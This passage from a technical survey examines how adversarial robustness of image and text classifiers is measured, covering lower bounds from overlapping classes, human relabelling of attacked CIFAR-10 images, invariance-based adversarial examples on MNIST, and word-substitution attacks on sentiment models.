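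Labelling each altered image by its nearest neighbour in the dataset doesn't solve the problem either, because an image can lie closer to a member of another class than to any member of its own, even when the classes are well separated (*Adversarial Feature Alignment*, 2024). *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) uses half the gap between classes as a standard radius for testing models on random corruptions, and states that this radius does not depend on which corruptions people can perceive. For CIFAR-10 the radius would be 0.106, or 27 of the 255 brightness steps.

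### Lower bounds from overlapping classes

If the balls around two differently labelled images do overlap, every classifier has a stability error on at least one of them, as with the paired inputs on the interval. With two classes and equally weighted images, a program can pair off as many conflicting images as possible, using each image at most once. If it finds three pairs among ten images, every classifier has a stability error of at least 30%. Finding the most pairs is a problem in optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. Here the cost is zero for a move within the budget and infinite for a longer one.

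García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, extend the calculation to many classes. Let p(x) be the probability of a correct answer that a classifier, which may randomise, can guarantee on dataset image x whatever the attacker does. Suppose several images with different labels have balls that share a point. At that point the classifier's probabilities for all labels add up to 1, so the guarantees for those images can add up to at most 1. The lowest possible error is then

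The value is 1 minus the largest average of p(x) over the dataset that any choice of p can reach, provided that p(x) sums to at most 1 over every such group.

If three images come from three different classes and their balls all share a point, the guarantees sum to at most 1, so their average is at most ⅓ and the error is at least ⅔. If the balls overlap only in pairs, each image can have a guarantee of ½, and the lower bound on the error falls to ½.

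Listing every group takes too long when there are many classes, so García Trillos and colleagues ignore groups above a chosen size. Dropping constraints can only lower the computed error, so the result is still a valid lower bound. In the example, ignoring the group of three would give an error of ½ instead of ⅔. Their aim is to let developers use such bounds to choose ε without training a network for every candidate value.

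Developers usually train networks to minimise cross-entropy, which is −log of the probability the network assigns to the right label, rather than a count of errors. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) derives lower bounds for a broad family of losses. For cross-entropy, the constraints on p are the same as before, and the bound is the smallest possible average of −log p(x). For the three images that share a point, the average loss is at least log 3, about 1.10. If they overlapped only in pairs, it would be at least log 2, about 0.69. A network whose robust loss is close to the bound cannot improve much at that budget, whatever its architecture.

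In both papers, each altered image keeps the label recorded for its original, so the bounds apply to stability error. If the recorded labels are correct, the bound is also a lower bound on v, the share of inputs whose correct label changes within S(x), because the oracle, used as a classifier, has a stability error of exactly v. A range for the true-label error also requires an upper bound on v, which overlap can't provide. For standard image datasets, Yang and colleagues report that earlier transport calculations gave only the trivial bound of zero at the usual radii, as one would expect from the gaps in their table.

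### Showing attacked images to people

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, examined images inside the ball instead. They trained a network that classified 93.68% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and 73.71% under AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The previous best under attack was about 71%. Their network misclassified 2,629 attacked images. (From its ordinary accuracy, it must have misclassified about 632 of them before the attack as well.)

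Three members of the research team labelled all 2,629 attacked images and their clean versions, in batches of 100 over several days, with no time limit. For each image they chose one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and marked their confidence as low or high. They had no "none of these" button. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts images, labelled the attacked images under similar instructions.

The human raters gave the original label to about 64% of the attacked images on average, and GPT-4 gave it to 44%. Average human accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean ones, and every rater's accuracy fell by at least 21%.

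Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid. The other 727 were invalid adversarial examples, meaning attacked inputs that no longer fit the label used to score the model. Accepting any single correct answer would have let in too many lucky guesses, because four raters guessing blindly among ten classes have a 34% chance of at least one correct answer but only a 5% chance of two or more.

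In 39% of the invalid images, most of the human labellers gave the same wrong answer as the network. These images had gained features of birds, deer or dogs and clearly showed the wrong class. The remaining invalid images no longer showed any clear object. For CIFAR-10, the distance check would allow a budget 3.4 times as large as the one that produced these images.

### Correcting the score

The network gave the original label on 10,000 − 2,629 = 7,371 attacked images, which is 73.71% of the test set. Bartoldson and colleagues remove the 727 invalid images from the total, which leaves 9,273. The corrected score is 7,371/9,273, or 79.49%.

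This differs from accuracy under the constrained-adversary loss, which would let the attacker return to each of the 727 images and look for a different change that fools the network and keeps the label. Accuracy would stay at 73.71% if the attacker succeeded every time, and would be (7,371 + 727)/10,000, or 80.98%, if it never did. Dropping the images amounts to assuming that the network would do as well on them as on the rest, which is generous because it has already failed on them once.

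The corrected score isn't accuracy under the true-label loss either. With people as the oracle, the network was right on the images that clearly showed another class, because it named the class that most people saw. It may also have been wrong on some of the 7,371 images that count as successes. If the attack changed the correct label of one of these and the network kept its old answer, the network was over-robust on that image. The raters did not label these images, so nobody knows how often this happened.

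RobustBench, the public leaderboard for this kind of test, listed a best score of 71% on CIFAR-10 at this budget when Bartoldson and colleagues wrote in 2024. It scored all attacked images, including invalid ones, against their original labels. The 71% is therefore a stability score and should be compared with 73.71%, not 79.49%.

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the benchmark. But AutoAttack computes new altered images for every network, so their list of 727 is specific to the attack on their own model. An image that became a convincing bird in that attack might still look like a cat after an attack on another network. A fair comparison between two networks therefore requires relabelling the altered images for both.

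### How far to trust the human ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues also estimate how well people would do on the whole benchmark. Of the 2,629 images that the network got wrong, people got about 1,675 right on average. Adding these to the 7,371 that the network got right gives 90.46%. On this estimate, a model with human-level robustness would score about 90%, so the network's 73.71% is closer to human performance than a comparison with 100% would suggest.

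The estimate assumes that people would label all of the other 7,371 images correctly. Some of those might confuse people too, which would lower the ceiling. The attack targeted the network, not the raters. Bartoldson and colleagues say the figures don't represent how people would do under a direct attack, which could only lower the ceiling further.

Not all of the human error comes from the attack. People also mislabelled roughly 300 to 400 of the clean versions (depending on whether the 25% drop is relative or in percentage points), compared with about 954 of the attacked ones. The network had failed on all of these images, so the set contains many that are hard to begin with. Because the rule for validity uses only the attacked versions, some of the 727 images may have been unrecognisable before the attack.

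The raters are also a narrow panel of three colleagues who know the dataset. Bartoldson et al. acknowledge that the panel is small and have put some of the images in a public quiz. Their estimate of human accuracy rises to 96.46% when they exclude the invalid images, but the increase is partly circular, because the rule excludes images precisely when the raters get them wrong.

They offer separate support from scaling laws. These are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount and quality of its training data. For a model of unlimited size with perfect data, one formula predicts a remaining loss of 0.48, which they convert to about 90% accuracy. This is strikingly close to the human figure, but the agreement depends on the formula. Their other formula for perfect data leaves a loss of 0.52, which converts to about 87%.

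They conclude that perfect robustness is impossible on this benchmark. The distance results contradict that for stability loss. CIFAR-10 images of different classes are far enough apart that some classifier could return the original label for every attacked image, including the 727 that people can't recognise. That classifier would score 100%, but it would have to give answers that people disagree with, such as "cat" for an image that everyone sees as a bird. The 90% is therefore better understood as the score above which a model has to disagree with people, and a model that scored well above it on a benchmark that uses original labels would be suspect.

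### When attacked images sway people

How much an attack changes what people see depends on which network it targets. Elsayed and colleagues made their images with ordinary networks, and those images misled people only when the viewing time was short. Bartoldson and colleagues contrast this with Gaziv and colleagues (2023), who found that small ℓ2 changes to high-resolution ImageNet photographs can mislead people, and do so more easily if the attacked network was robustly trained. In both the Gaziv and Bartoldson studies, extra time did not always help people find the original class. Bartoldson and colleagues also cite Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) among the studies in which people are susceptible to attacked images at higher resolutions or under other norms.

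One explanation is that robust networks rely on some of the same image features as people. To make such a network classify an image as a bird, an attacker has to draw something that looks like a bird. If this is right, copying the original label was fairly safe for the fragile networks of 2014 and becomes less safe as defences improve. The scores of the best models on a leaderboard would also need the largest correction.

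Viewing time affects how people label an image, so whether the true label has changed can depend on who the oracle is. An image that misleads people at a glance but not on inspection keeps its original label if the oracle is a careful annotator, but its label may have changed if the oracle is a driver glancing at a road sign. Researchers should set the time limit for labelling to match the time available to the person whose judgement they want the model to reproduce.

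### Attacks without a norm bound

Some attacks recolour a photograph or redraw it with an image generator, and may change every pixel by a large amount. A distance check cannot show that the label survived such a change, so the evidence has to come from people. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) provides a protocol for testing these attacks with online participants. An attack counts as successful if the label people most often give is the same before and after the change, the model gives a different label, and people's ratings of how modified the image looks differ from their ratings of real photographs by at most a small tolerance.

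Their study tests the last condition. Each participant rates 50 real and 50 attacked ImageNet photographs on a scale from −2, "definitely modified", to +2, "definitely real". Participants must first pass a colour-blindness test and pick out the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. Six further items in the main task check whether they are paying attention. Of 599 people invited, 346 produced usable data. Resampling the first three experiments suggested that 50 participants per attack are enough for a stable average.

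Fazlija and colleagues use an equivalence test. An ordinary significance test that finds no difference between real and attacked images may have had too few participants to detect one. An equivalence test assumes that the averages differ by more than a set margin, here 0.2 points, and researchers may call the images indistinguishable only if the data reject that assumption. The same logic applies to a claim that an attack leaves labels unchanged.

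The table shows their results for six attacks on an adversarially trained network. The first three attacks change colours, and the others use diffusion models, a type of image generator. The last column gives the share of attacked images that GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, rated as modified.

| Attack | Success against the network | Mean rating, attacked | Mean rating, real | Flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
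| SemAdv | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 89% |
| cAdv | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 90% |
| NCF | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 95% |
| DiffAttack | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 89% |
| AdvPP | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 29% |
| ACA | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 61% |

None of the attacks came close to the margin of 0.2. Even for AdvPP, the subtlest attack, the averages were 1.1 points apart. GPT-4o costs about $5 per attack, compared with about £215 for a human study. But it missed most of the AdvPP images, so it is least reliable for the attacks that are hardest to see.

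These ratings do not measure whether the images kept their true labels. A lizard photograph tinted bright red looks modified but still shows a lizard. Conversely, a natural-looking image of the wrong class would get a good rating, which is a more serious error for a robustness claim. Fazlija and colleagues describe ACA's outputs as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, often with the main object drawn in an abstract way, but participants were not asked what they would call that object. Replacing the rating scale with a choice of classes would make the protocol a test of label invariance, and the participant screening could stay the same.

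### Setting up a relabelling study

Testers should draw the sample at random from all attacked test images, including those on which the model kept the original label. Bartoldson and colleagues relabelled only the failures, which is enough to correct a stability score but misses cases of over-robustness. With 400 random images, a tester can estimate a rate of changed true labels near 7% to within about 2.5 percentage points. If the true label has changed on none of 300 random images, the rate for that attack is below 1% with 95% confidence.

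Raters should also label the clean images, preferably with different people seeing the clean and attacked versions of each image, so that nobody remembers an earlier answer. A disagreement between raters and the dataset's label on an attacked image is evidence against label invariance only if raters gave the clean version that label. If they didn't, the label was doubtful before the attack, and the image should be counted separately.

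Giving raters a "none of these" option separates images that now show another class from images that show nothing recognisable. If raters agree on a new class, the model should give that label, but if they see no class, no label is correct and the best response may be to decline to answer. Without this option, raters have to guess, and some guesses match the original label by luck, so the count of invalid images comes out too low.

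Researchers should fix the agreement threshold and the number of raters per image before anyone sees the results. Reporting the score under a stricter and a looser threshold shows how much it depends on the threshold chosen.

Even a careful study of this kind covers only the altered images that one attack produced. AutoAttack searches for images that change the model's answer, whether or not the correct label changes. A ball can therefore contain many images of another class that no rater sees. Finding them requires a search for images that change the oracle's label.

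## Building inputs whose true label changes while the model's answer does not

Invariance-based adversarial examples are inputs altered so that the correct label changes but the model's answer does not. In the usual sensitivity-based adversarial examples, a small change alters the model's answer while the correct label stays the same. The model is wrong in both cases, but the stability loss counts an invariance-based example as a success, and only the true-label loss counts it as an error.

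### From unlimited changes to bounded ones

The term "invariance-based adversarial example" comes from *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018). The paper defines x* as such an example for x if their true labels differ, O(x*) ≠ O(x), while the network's output is the same for both. The output can be the final label, the scores for all classes, or the activations of an inner layer. The definition does not limit how much x* can differ from x.

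Jacobsen and colleagues made such images with a network that can run backwards. An ordinary network discards information on the way to its answer, but theirs turns each image into a list of as many numbers as the image has, from which it can rebuild the image exactly. For ImageNet, 1,000 of these numbers are the class scores, and the rest don't affect the classification. They combined the class scores of one image with the unused numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second image, but the network gave it the same 1,000 class probabilities as the first. The network was a reasonably good classifier, with an error rate of 29.5% on ImageNet, against 24.7% for ResNet-50, a standard network. A gradient search produced similar pictures for an ordinary network.

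Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the failure partly to cross-entropy training, which trains a network to predict the label but does not require it to use every relevant feature. To show this, they added one pixel to each MNIST training digit, whose position revealed the class. A standard network classified all the training images correctly but misclassified 74% of the original test images, which lacked the extra pixel.

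Without a limit on distance, the definition allows a trivial attack. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, point out that an attacker who starts from an 8 could simply submit any ordinary digit that the model happens to mistake for an 8. They therefore add a bound. For an input x that the model classifies correctly, x* is an ε-bounded invariance-based adversarial example if:

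- f(x*) = f(x), so the model's answer is the same;
- O(x*) ≠ O(x), and the oracle assigns x* to a real class rather than calling it unrecognisable;
- x* lies within distance ε of x.

If label invariance holds throughout the ball, no such x* exists. Finding one therefore shows that the model errs and that label invariance fails at x.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) uses an artificial task to show why testers need both kinds of attack. Each input is a point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the label is the sphere it lies on. The classifier measures a point's distance from the centre using only 490 of the 500 coordinates, and is almost perfect on ordinary test data.

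An attacker can take a point on the inner sphere and increase its ten ignored coordinates until it lies on the outer sphere. The classifier still outputs "inner", which is now wrong. An attacker can also take a point on the outer sphere, shrink the 490 coordinates the classifier uses, and enlarge the other ten to keep the point on the outer sphere. This changes the classifier's output to "inner". If attacks must end on one of the two spheres, sensitivity-based attacks alone will find no errors from starting points on the inner sphere.

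### Why no radius prevents both errors

Tramèr and colleagues define the distance from x to the nearest change of class as

ε*(x) = the smallest ‖Δ‖ for which O(x + Δ) is a real class other than O(x).

They call a distance measure aligned with the oracle if every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. Common norms are not aligned for photographs. In one of their examples, an ℓ2 change of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same ℓ2 size leaves the goldfinch easy to recognise.

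Suppose the distance is misaligned at x. Let x₂ be the nearest input of another class, at distance ε*(x), and let x₁ be an input of the same class as x that is at least as far away. A developer who makes the model's answer constant within ε of x has two options:

- If ε is smaller than ε*(x), the ball excludes x₁. The model may answer wrongly there, and x₁ is then a sensitivity-based error.
- If ε is at least ε*(x), the ball includes x₂. The model must give x₂ the same answer as x, so x₂ is an invariance-based adversarial example.

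Choosing a separate radius for each input, as Chowdhury and Urner propose, doesn't remove the difficulty, because the argument already concerns a single x. Too large a radius forces an error, while a small radius only leaves one possible, since the model may still classify x₁ correctly from what it learned on other examples. A perfect classifier makes neither error, but constancy within a ball of any size can't guarantee perfection.

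### A distance that matches the oracle

An aligned distance measure would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. An aligned distance for handwritten digits would always place an image closer to an example of its own digit than to an example of any other. A nearest-neighbour classifier could then store one labelled example of each digit, give each new image the label of the closest example, and never make a mistake.

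Conversely, we can construct an aligned distance from a perfect classifier. We set the distance between two inputs to 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 if it doesn't. Every input is then closer to its own class than to any other.

A norm-based budget can be safe despite the lemma. Alignment is a strong condition, because it requires even the two most different 4s to be closer to each other than either is to any 9. To copy labels safely, a developer needs only a radius within which the true label of x stays constant, and such a radius can exist under a misaligned norm. But the developer can't expect a ball of that radius to contain all the harmless changes that the model should withstand.

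### Drawing another digit inside the ball

On MNIST, a faint stroke can change the digit that people see. Jacobsen and colleagues illustrate this with a model that turns every pixel brighter than 0.5 white and every other pixel black before classifying the image. Because most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, changes smaller than 0.5 rarely affect the model's answer. But an attacker can turn a 1 into a 4 by drawing the missing strokes in a grey just below 0.5. People see a 4, but the model turns the added strokes black before classifying the image, so its answer stays the same.

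Tramèr and colleagues automate the search for such changes. Their ℓ0 version, which tries to change as few pixels as possible, works as follows:

1. Take a test image, say an 8, and collect the training images of every other digit.
2. Rotate these images by up to 20 degrees, shift them by up to 6 of the 28 pixels, shear them by up to 20% and resize them by up to 50%. The method assumes that these transformations preserve the digit.
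3. Find the transformed image closest to the 8, say a 3.
4. Mark the pixels where the two images differ by more than 0.5, and group them into regions.
5. Apply every combination of regions to the 8. With three regions there are eight candidates.
6. Score the candidates with an image generator trained on digits, which estimates how likely each is to be a genuine example of its class. This step avoids having people inspect every candidate.
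7. Ask people what the chosen image shows.

Some differences between the 8 and the 3, such as a slightly longer stroke at the bottom, have nothing to do with the class. Leaving these out halves the number of changed pixels on average. The successful images differed from their originals in about 26 of 784 pixels.

The ℓ∞ version skips the grouping. It chooses a target digit that tends to give convincing results (such as a 7 or a 4 when the original is a 1) and moves every pixel towards the target image by at most ε.

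Neither version uses the model under test to build inputs, so one set of human labels can serve for every model. But the search doesn't target any one model's weaknesses, so an attack designed for a specific model might find more errors.

### What people saw

Tramèr and colleagues applied each automated attack to 100 random test images. One of the researchers also edited 50 test images by hand, using a program that enforced the pixel limit. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unmodified. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the people who labelled an image agreed on a digit other than the original.

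| Images | Share whose label changed |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0% |
| ℓ0, automated | 55% |
| ℓ∞ at 0.3, automated | 21% |
| ℓ∞ at 0.3, hand-made | 26% |
| ℓ∞ at 0.4, automated | 37% |
| ℓ∞ at 0.4, hand-made | 88% |

The raters were reliable on ordinary digits. All of them gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unmodified images, and over 90% agreed on the other two.

The ℓ0 figure is uncertain because the reported counts are inconsistent. The 2020 paper reports 55 images with a new label, 34 with the original label and 18 without agreement, which adds up to 107 out of 100. An earlier account of the same attack, the 2019 paper by Jacobsen and colleagues, gives 48, 34 and 18 in its text. The text also reports 14 changed labels for ℓ∞ at 0.3, but the paper's table gives 55% for ℓ0 and 21% for ℓ∞. Perhaps the higher figures count the most common answer, while the lower ones require 70% agreement.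 Both sets of figures support the conclusion that labels often change.

These results show that an MNIST image's true label can change within a radius that passes the distance check. At radius 0.3, the balls around training images of different classes don't overlap, but at least a fifth of the sampled test images have a recognisable image of another digit within that distance. The rates in the table are lower bounds, because a failed attempt doesn't show that no such image exists. The gap between 37% and 88% at radius 0.4 shows how much an automated search can miss.

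Jacobsen and colleagues also found that some pairs of digits were much easier to confuse than others, so a radius that is safe for one pair may be too large for another, even within one dataset.

### Whether robust models do worse

Tramèr and colleagues next checked how often existing models agreed with the new human labels on the images whose label had changed. The table lists this agreement alongside each model's stability accuracy, the share of test images that keep their original label under an ordinary sensitivity-based attack.

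| Model | Stability accuracy, ℓ0 budget of 25 pixels | Agreement with people, ℓ0 images | Stability accuracy, ℓ∞ at 0.4 | Agreement with people, ℓ∞ at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 80% | 0% | 51% |
| ℓ0 Sparse | 45% | 38% | 0% | 27% |
| ABS | 43% | 58% | 0% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 63% | 47% | 60% | 8% |
| Trained for ℓ∞ at 0.3 | 0% | 56% | 7% | 16% |
| Trained for ℓ2 at 2 | 40% | 27% | 0% | 19% |

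ABS has a separate generator for each digit and compares an image with what each one can produce. Binary-ABS does the same with black-and-white pixels. ℓ0 Sparse applies a transform meant to cancel changes to a few pixels. The last two models had adversarial training. Some models in the table were tested on changes they were never claimed to withstand, so some of the low scores are not failures of a stated defence.

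The problem is clearest for Binary-ABS, which keeps the original label on 60% of images under an ordinary attack at distance 0.4 but matches human labels on only 8% of images whose true label has changed within that distance.

The undefended model agrees with people most often in both columns, but this comparison mixes different designs and depends on the undefended model chosen. In the 2019 paper, the undefended model agreed with people on only 54% of the changed ℓ0 images, slightly below ABS and the model trained for ℓ∞. For ℓ∞ changes of 0.3, it agreed on none, so it did no better than the defended models. The samples are also small. At 0.3, only 21 images had changed labels, so the 33% agreement that the 2020 paper reports for its undefended model is seven images.

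Tramèr and colleagues provide better evidence by comparing networks of the same design, trained against attacks of increasing size up to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. Training against larger changes raised stability accuracy but lowered agreement with people on the invariance-based examples. The effect appeared even in models trained for radii below 0.1. It also extended beyond the training radius. A model trained at 0.2 had only 6% stability accuracy at 0.3, yet it did worse than an undefended model on invariance-based examples at 0.3 and above.

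Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, found an effect in the same direction with their own network. Adversarial training at 0.3 raised the network's stability accuracy from 0% to 88.9% but lowered its agreement with people from 80.0% to 57.9% on 100 of the hand-made images from Tramèr and colleagues. Accuracy on ordinary digits fell by less than four percentage points, so a standard test would barely have shown the change.

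### What the broken certificate still proves

Tramèr and colleagues also tested a 2019 network by Zhang and colleagues, whose certificate guarantees 87% accuracy on the MNIST test set under ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.4. On all 100 automatically generated images at that radius, including those whose label had not changed, the network returned the original test label 96% of the time and agreed with people's labels 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the 50 hand-made images, it agreed with people 12% of the time, close to the 10% expected from random guessing among ten digits.

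The proof behind the certificate is correct. For at least 87% of test images, the network returns the original label on every image within 0.4 of the original. The stability error is therefore at most 13%, and there are no sensitivity-based adversarial examples within that distance of the certified images. The certificate doesn't prove that the original label is right for all of the images in that range.

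Combined with the human labels, the certificate is evidence that the network makes errors near most test images. If the hand-made images are representative, 88% of test images have an image of another digit within 0.4. At least 87% have a certified constant answer. At least 87 + 88 − 100 = 75% of test images must therefore be in both groups, and the network must be wrong somewhere in the ball around each of them. Its true-label error is then at least 75%. With only 50 hand-made images, that estimate could be off by ten percentage points or more, but it would still be far above the 13% error that a reader might infer from the certificate.

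By the same reasoning, a classifier that always agreed with people would have a stability accuracy of at most about 12% at radius 0.4, because it would change its answer wherever people do. Any higher score therefore requires over-robustness.

### Why such models still score well on test data

A model can classify new test digits correctly yet give the same answer when a digit is altered enough to change its true class. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with overly-robust features, which predict the label in the dataset and are very hard to alter, but do not determine the oracle's label.

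In MNIST, 8s use more ink than most digits, so the number of bright pixels is fairly predictive of whether an image shows an 8, though it would be a poor guide for arbitrary pictures. An ℓ∞ change of 0.4 has little effect on this count. A model that relies on it can classify ordinary 8s correctly and still answer "8" when an attacker redraws one as a 3.

They make the idea precise with an artificial task. Let z be +1 or −1 with equal probability.

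- The feature x₁ equals z/2, and the oracle's label is the sign of x₁.
- The feature x₂ equals z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2, and −z otherwise.
- A further d features are normally distributed with mean z/√d and variance k.

In the real world, k is large. With k = 100, x₂ matches z only 50.5% of the time, so it is nearly useless for predicting z. People who build datasets remove odd and untidy examples, which Tramèr and colleagues model as lowering k to just above 1. With k = 1.02, x₂ matches z 99% of the time.

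The classifier that returns the sign of x₂ is 99% accurate on the cleaned data, ignoring a little label noise in the data model. Since x₂ is always +1 or −1, an attacker who can change each feature by at most 0.99 can't reverse its sign, so the classifier's accuracy against the original labels remains 99% under attack. But the same attacker can reverse the sign of x₁, which is only 0.5 from zero. This changes the correct label but not the classifier's answer, so its accuracy under the true-label loss is 0%.

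An accurate classifier trained without regard to attacks has the opposite weakness. An attacker can change its answer by slightly shifting all d weak features, as in the task of Tsipras and colleagues, but here the shift leaves the correct label unchanged.

More test data from the same source would not reveal the problem, because x₂ is just as predictive in the new data. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that MNIST behaves similarly. Its digits are centred and straightened, so even an infinitely large collection prepared the same way might not contain their altered images. Data augmentation that randomises features known to be irrelevant can discourage a model from relying on them. In Tramèr and colleagues' experiments, it helped but did not solve the problem.

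### How far the MNIST results reach

MNIST is a very simple dataset, and its 0.3 and 0.4 budgets are large. Tramèr and colleagues chose it because in 2020 it was the only vision task on which models withstood sizeable changes. They expected the same trade-off on other tasks once defences improved. For CIFAR-10, they cite earlier work in which ℓ∞ changes of 25/255 reliably misled people, and changes of 32/255, which some defences of the time aimed to withstand, could turn one class into another. At the usual budget of 8/255, Bartoldson and colleagues found that about 7% of attacked test images no longer fitted their labels. That share is much smaller than on MNIST, but their attack was designed to change the model's answer, not the oracle's.

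The most dramatic MNIST figures also rest on 50 images that one researcher drew with the aim of changing the digit. These images work as counterexamples, since one valid image is enough to show that the label changes inside a ball, but relying on them limits how precisely anyone can estimate the share of test images affected.

Rauter and colleagues found that the automated procedure does not label its images correctly, so they had ten people label 500 of them and used the most common answer for each. This does not affect the success rates from 2020, which come from human labels. But anyone who trusts the automatic labels will count some of the model's correct answers as errors, and training on those labels can do serious damage.

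Work on larger images has so far confirmed parts of the argument separately. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) altered ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, showed each one to online participants for a fifth of a second, and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. With an ℓ2 budget of 30, equivalent to changing every colour value by about 20 steps out of 255, around 90% of answers no longer named the original class. When the attack aimed at a particular class, people chose that class 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

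So label invariance fails for people at that budget on natural photographs. But Gaziv and colleagues designed the changes to alter a network's answer, and people switched to the same new class as the network. The study therefore doesn't show a model giving the same answer after the true label has changed. The budget is also ten times the radius of 3 they used to train their main network, so the result doesn't show that labels change within the training radius.

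*Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that changes what an image shows while keeping the network's answer the same. It starts from one photograph, such as a goose, and moves step by step towards another, such as a terrier. At each step it removes the part of the movement that would change the network's confidence in "goose", and adds a small correction to keep that confidence high. The final image looks like the terrier, but the network still classifies it as a goose with high confidence. For about 1,000 starting photographs with five targets each, a standard ResNet-50 averaged 96% confidence in the original class along the straight lines between the starting photographs and the final images, and an adversarially trained one averaged 93%.

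These changes replace the whole picture, so they lie far outside the 4/255 radius of the adversarial training but fit the unbounded definition from 2018. For the standard network, the final image differs from the real terrier photograph by only about 0.05 in ℓ∞ distance on average, so relative to that photograph it is also an ordinary sensitivity-based example. However, an unbroken path of images that the network confidently labels "goose" connects it to the original goose, and standard attacks that made one photograph resemble another class to the network did not produce such a path. The evidence that the images look like their targets comes from image-similarity measures and inspection, not from a panel of raters.

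Balasubramanian and colleagues also measured confidence across triangles formed by a starting image and two final images. Adversarial training raised average confidence in the original class from 56% to 83% for ResNet-50 but lowered it from 68% to 59% for a second type of network. The MNIST finding that robust training makes answers more constant therefore doesn't hold for every network and every distance. It may not hold inside the network either. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that two images of different classes with nearly identical class scores are harder to find for robust models, even though these models' final answers are more constant within a ball.

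Some recent definitions exclude the problem. Like the constrained-adversary loss, *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) counts a change as adversarial only if it keeps the true label. A model with no errors under that definition can still give its old answer for every image altered to show another class.

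## Checking text, graphs and programs

Text, graphs and programs have no pixels to compare, but researchers can count an attacker's edits, such as words replaced or links added. A small count is weak evidence that the label stayed the same, since replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review changes only one word but can reverse the label. Researchers therefore have to get their evidence from readers for text, from a formula for artificial graphs, and from the way the attack is constructed for programs.

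### Word substitution and automatic filters

Most attacks on text classifiers replace words. A typical attack removes each word in turn to measure how far the model's confidence falls, then tries replacements for the words that mattered most until the model's answer changes. The replacements come from a thesaurus, from word embeddings (lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together), or from a masked language model, which fills a gap in a sentence with words that fit. Attackers usually keep the original label if they have changed few words, as Shao, Liu and colleagues note in *AdvExpander* (2020).

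Replacing a word with a near-synonym can reverse the label. Changing "The humour is childlike" to "The humour is childish" turns praise into a complaint, although people use the two words in similar sentences. Opposites cause the same problem, because "great" and "awful" can fill the same blank in a sentence. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) note in *Adversarial GLUE* that BERT, a masked language model, doesn't distinguish synonyms from antonyms, so an attack that uses it needs synonym dictionaries to remove the antonyms.

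Most attacks also run automatic filters. In *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues, 2024), a paraphrase counts as a valid attack only if it passes these tests:

- A model trained to compare sentences gives less than a 0.2 probability that the paraphrase contradicts the original.
- The embeddings of the two sentences have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, where 1 means that they point in the same direction.
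- Another model gives at least a 0.5 probability that the paraphrase is acceptable English.
- The two lengths differ by no more than 30 characters.

The contradiction test is a substitute for checking label invariance directly, because the paraphrase has no recorded label. But a sentence can change class without contradicting the original. For example, adding "and dull" to "The film is short" can make a review negative without contradicting it. Roth and colleagues also had to ban paraphrases that began or ended with words such as "however", which their attack had learned to add to soften a sentence regardless of its true class. Their filters still passed one successful attack that shortened a sales figure of "EUR 59.9 million" to "EUR 59".

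Grammar checks tell us even less about the label, since "The humour is childish" is grammatical. They also miss errors that readers notice. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), a standard grammar checker found errors in 17.7% of attacked texts, while people who saw the originals alongside reported new errors in 40.6%.

A rule can sometimes preserve a label that describes how two texts relate. Shao and colleagues attack models that decide whether two questions are paraphrases by inserting phrases instead of replacing words. If the questions are paraphrases, the attack adds the same phrase to the same part of both. For example, if both questions ask what "most people" don't know, the attack can change this to "most people whom I interviewed" in each, and the questions should still be paraphrases. No such rule preserves the label of a film review,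 because an inserted phrase can express an opinion.

### What readers make of attacked texts

Dyrmishi and colleagues tested the assumption with 378 people. They ran nine word-substitution attacks against models trained on film and service reviews, and selected over 3,000 texts of at most 50 words. In the first part of the questionnaire, each participant labelled five attacked and five original texts as positive or negative, never seeing two versions of the same text. Participants correctly labelled 71.86% of attacked texts, compared with 88.78% of originals.

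| Attack | How it works | Texts that readers labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | Masked language model | 55.4% |
| CLARE | Masked language model | 55.4% |
| PSO | Evolutionary search | 63.5% |
| BERTAttack | Masked language model | 71.1% |
| PWWS | Greedy search | 74.8% |
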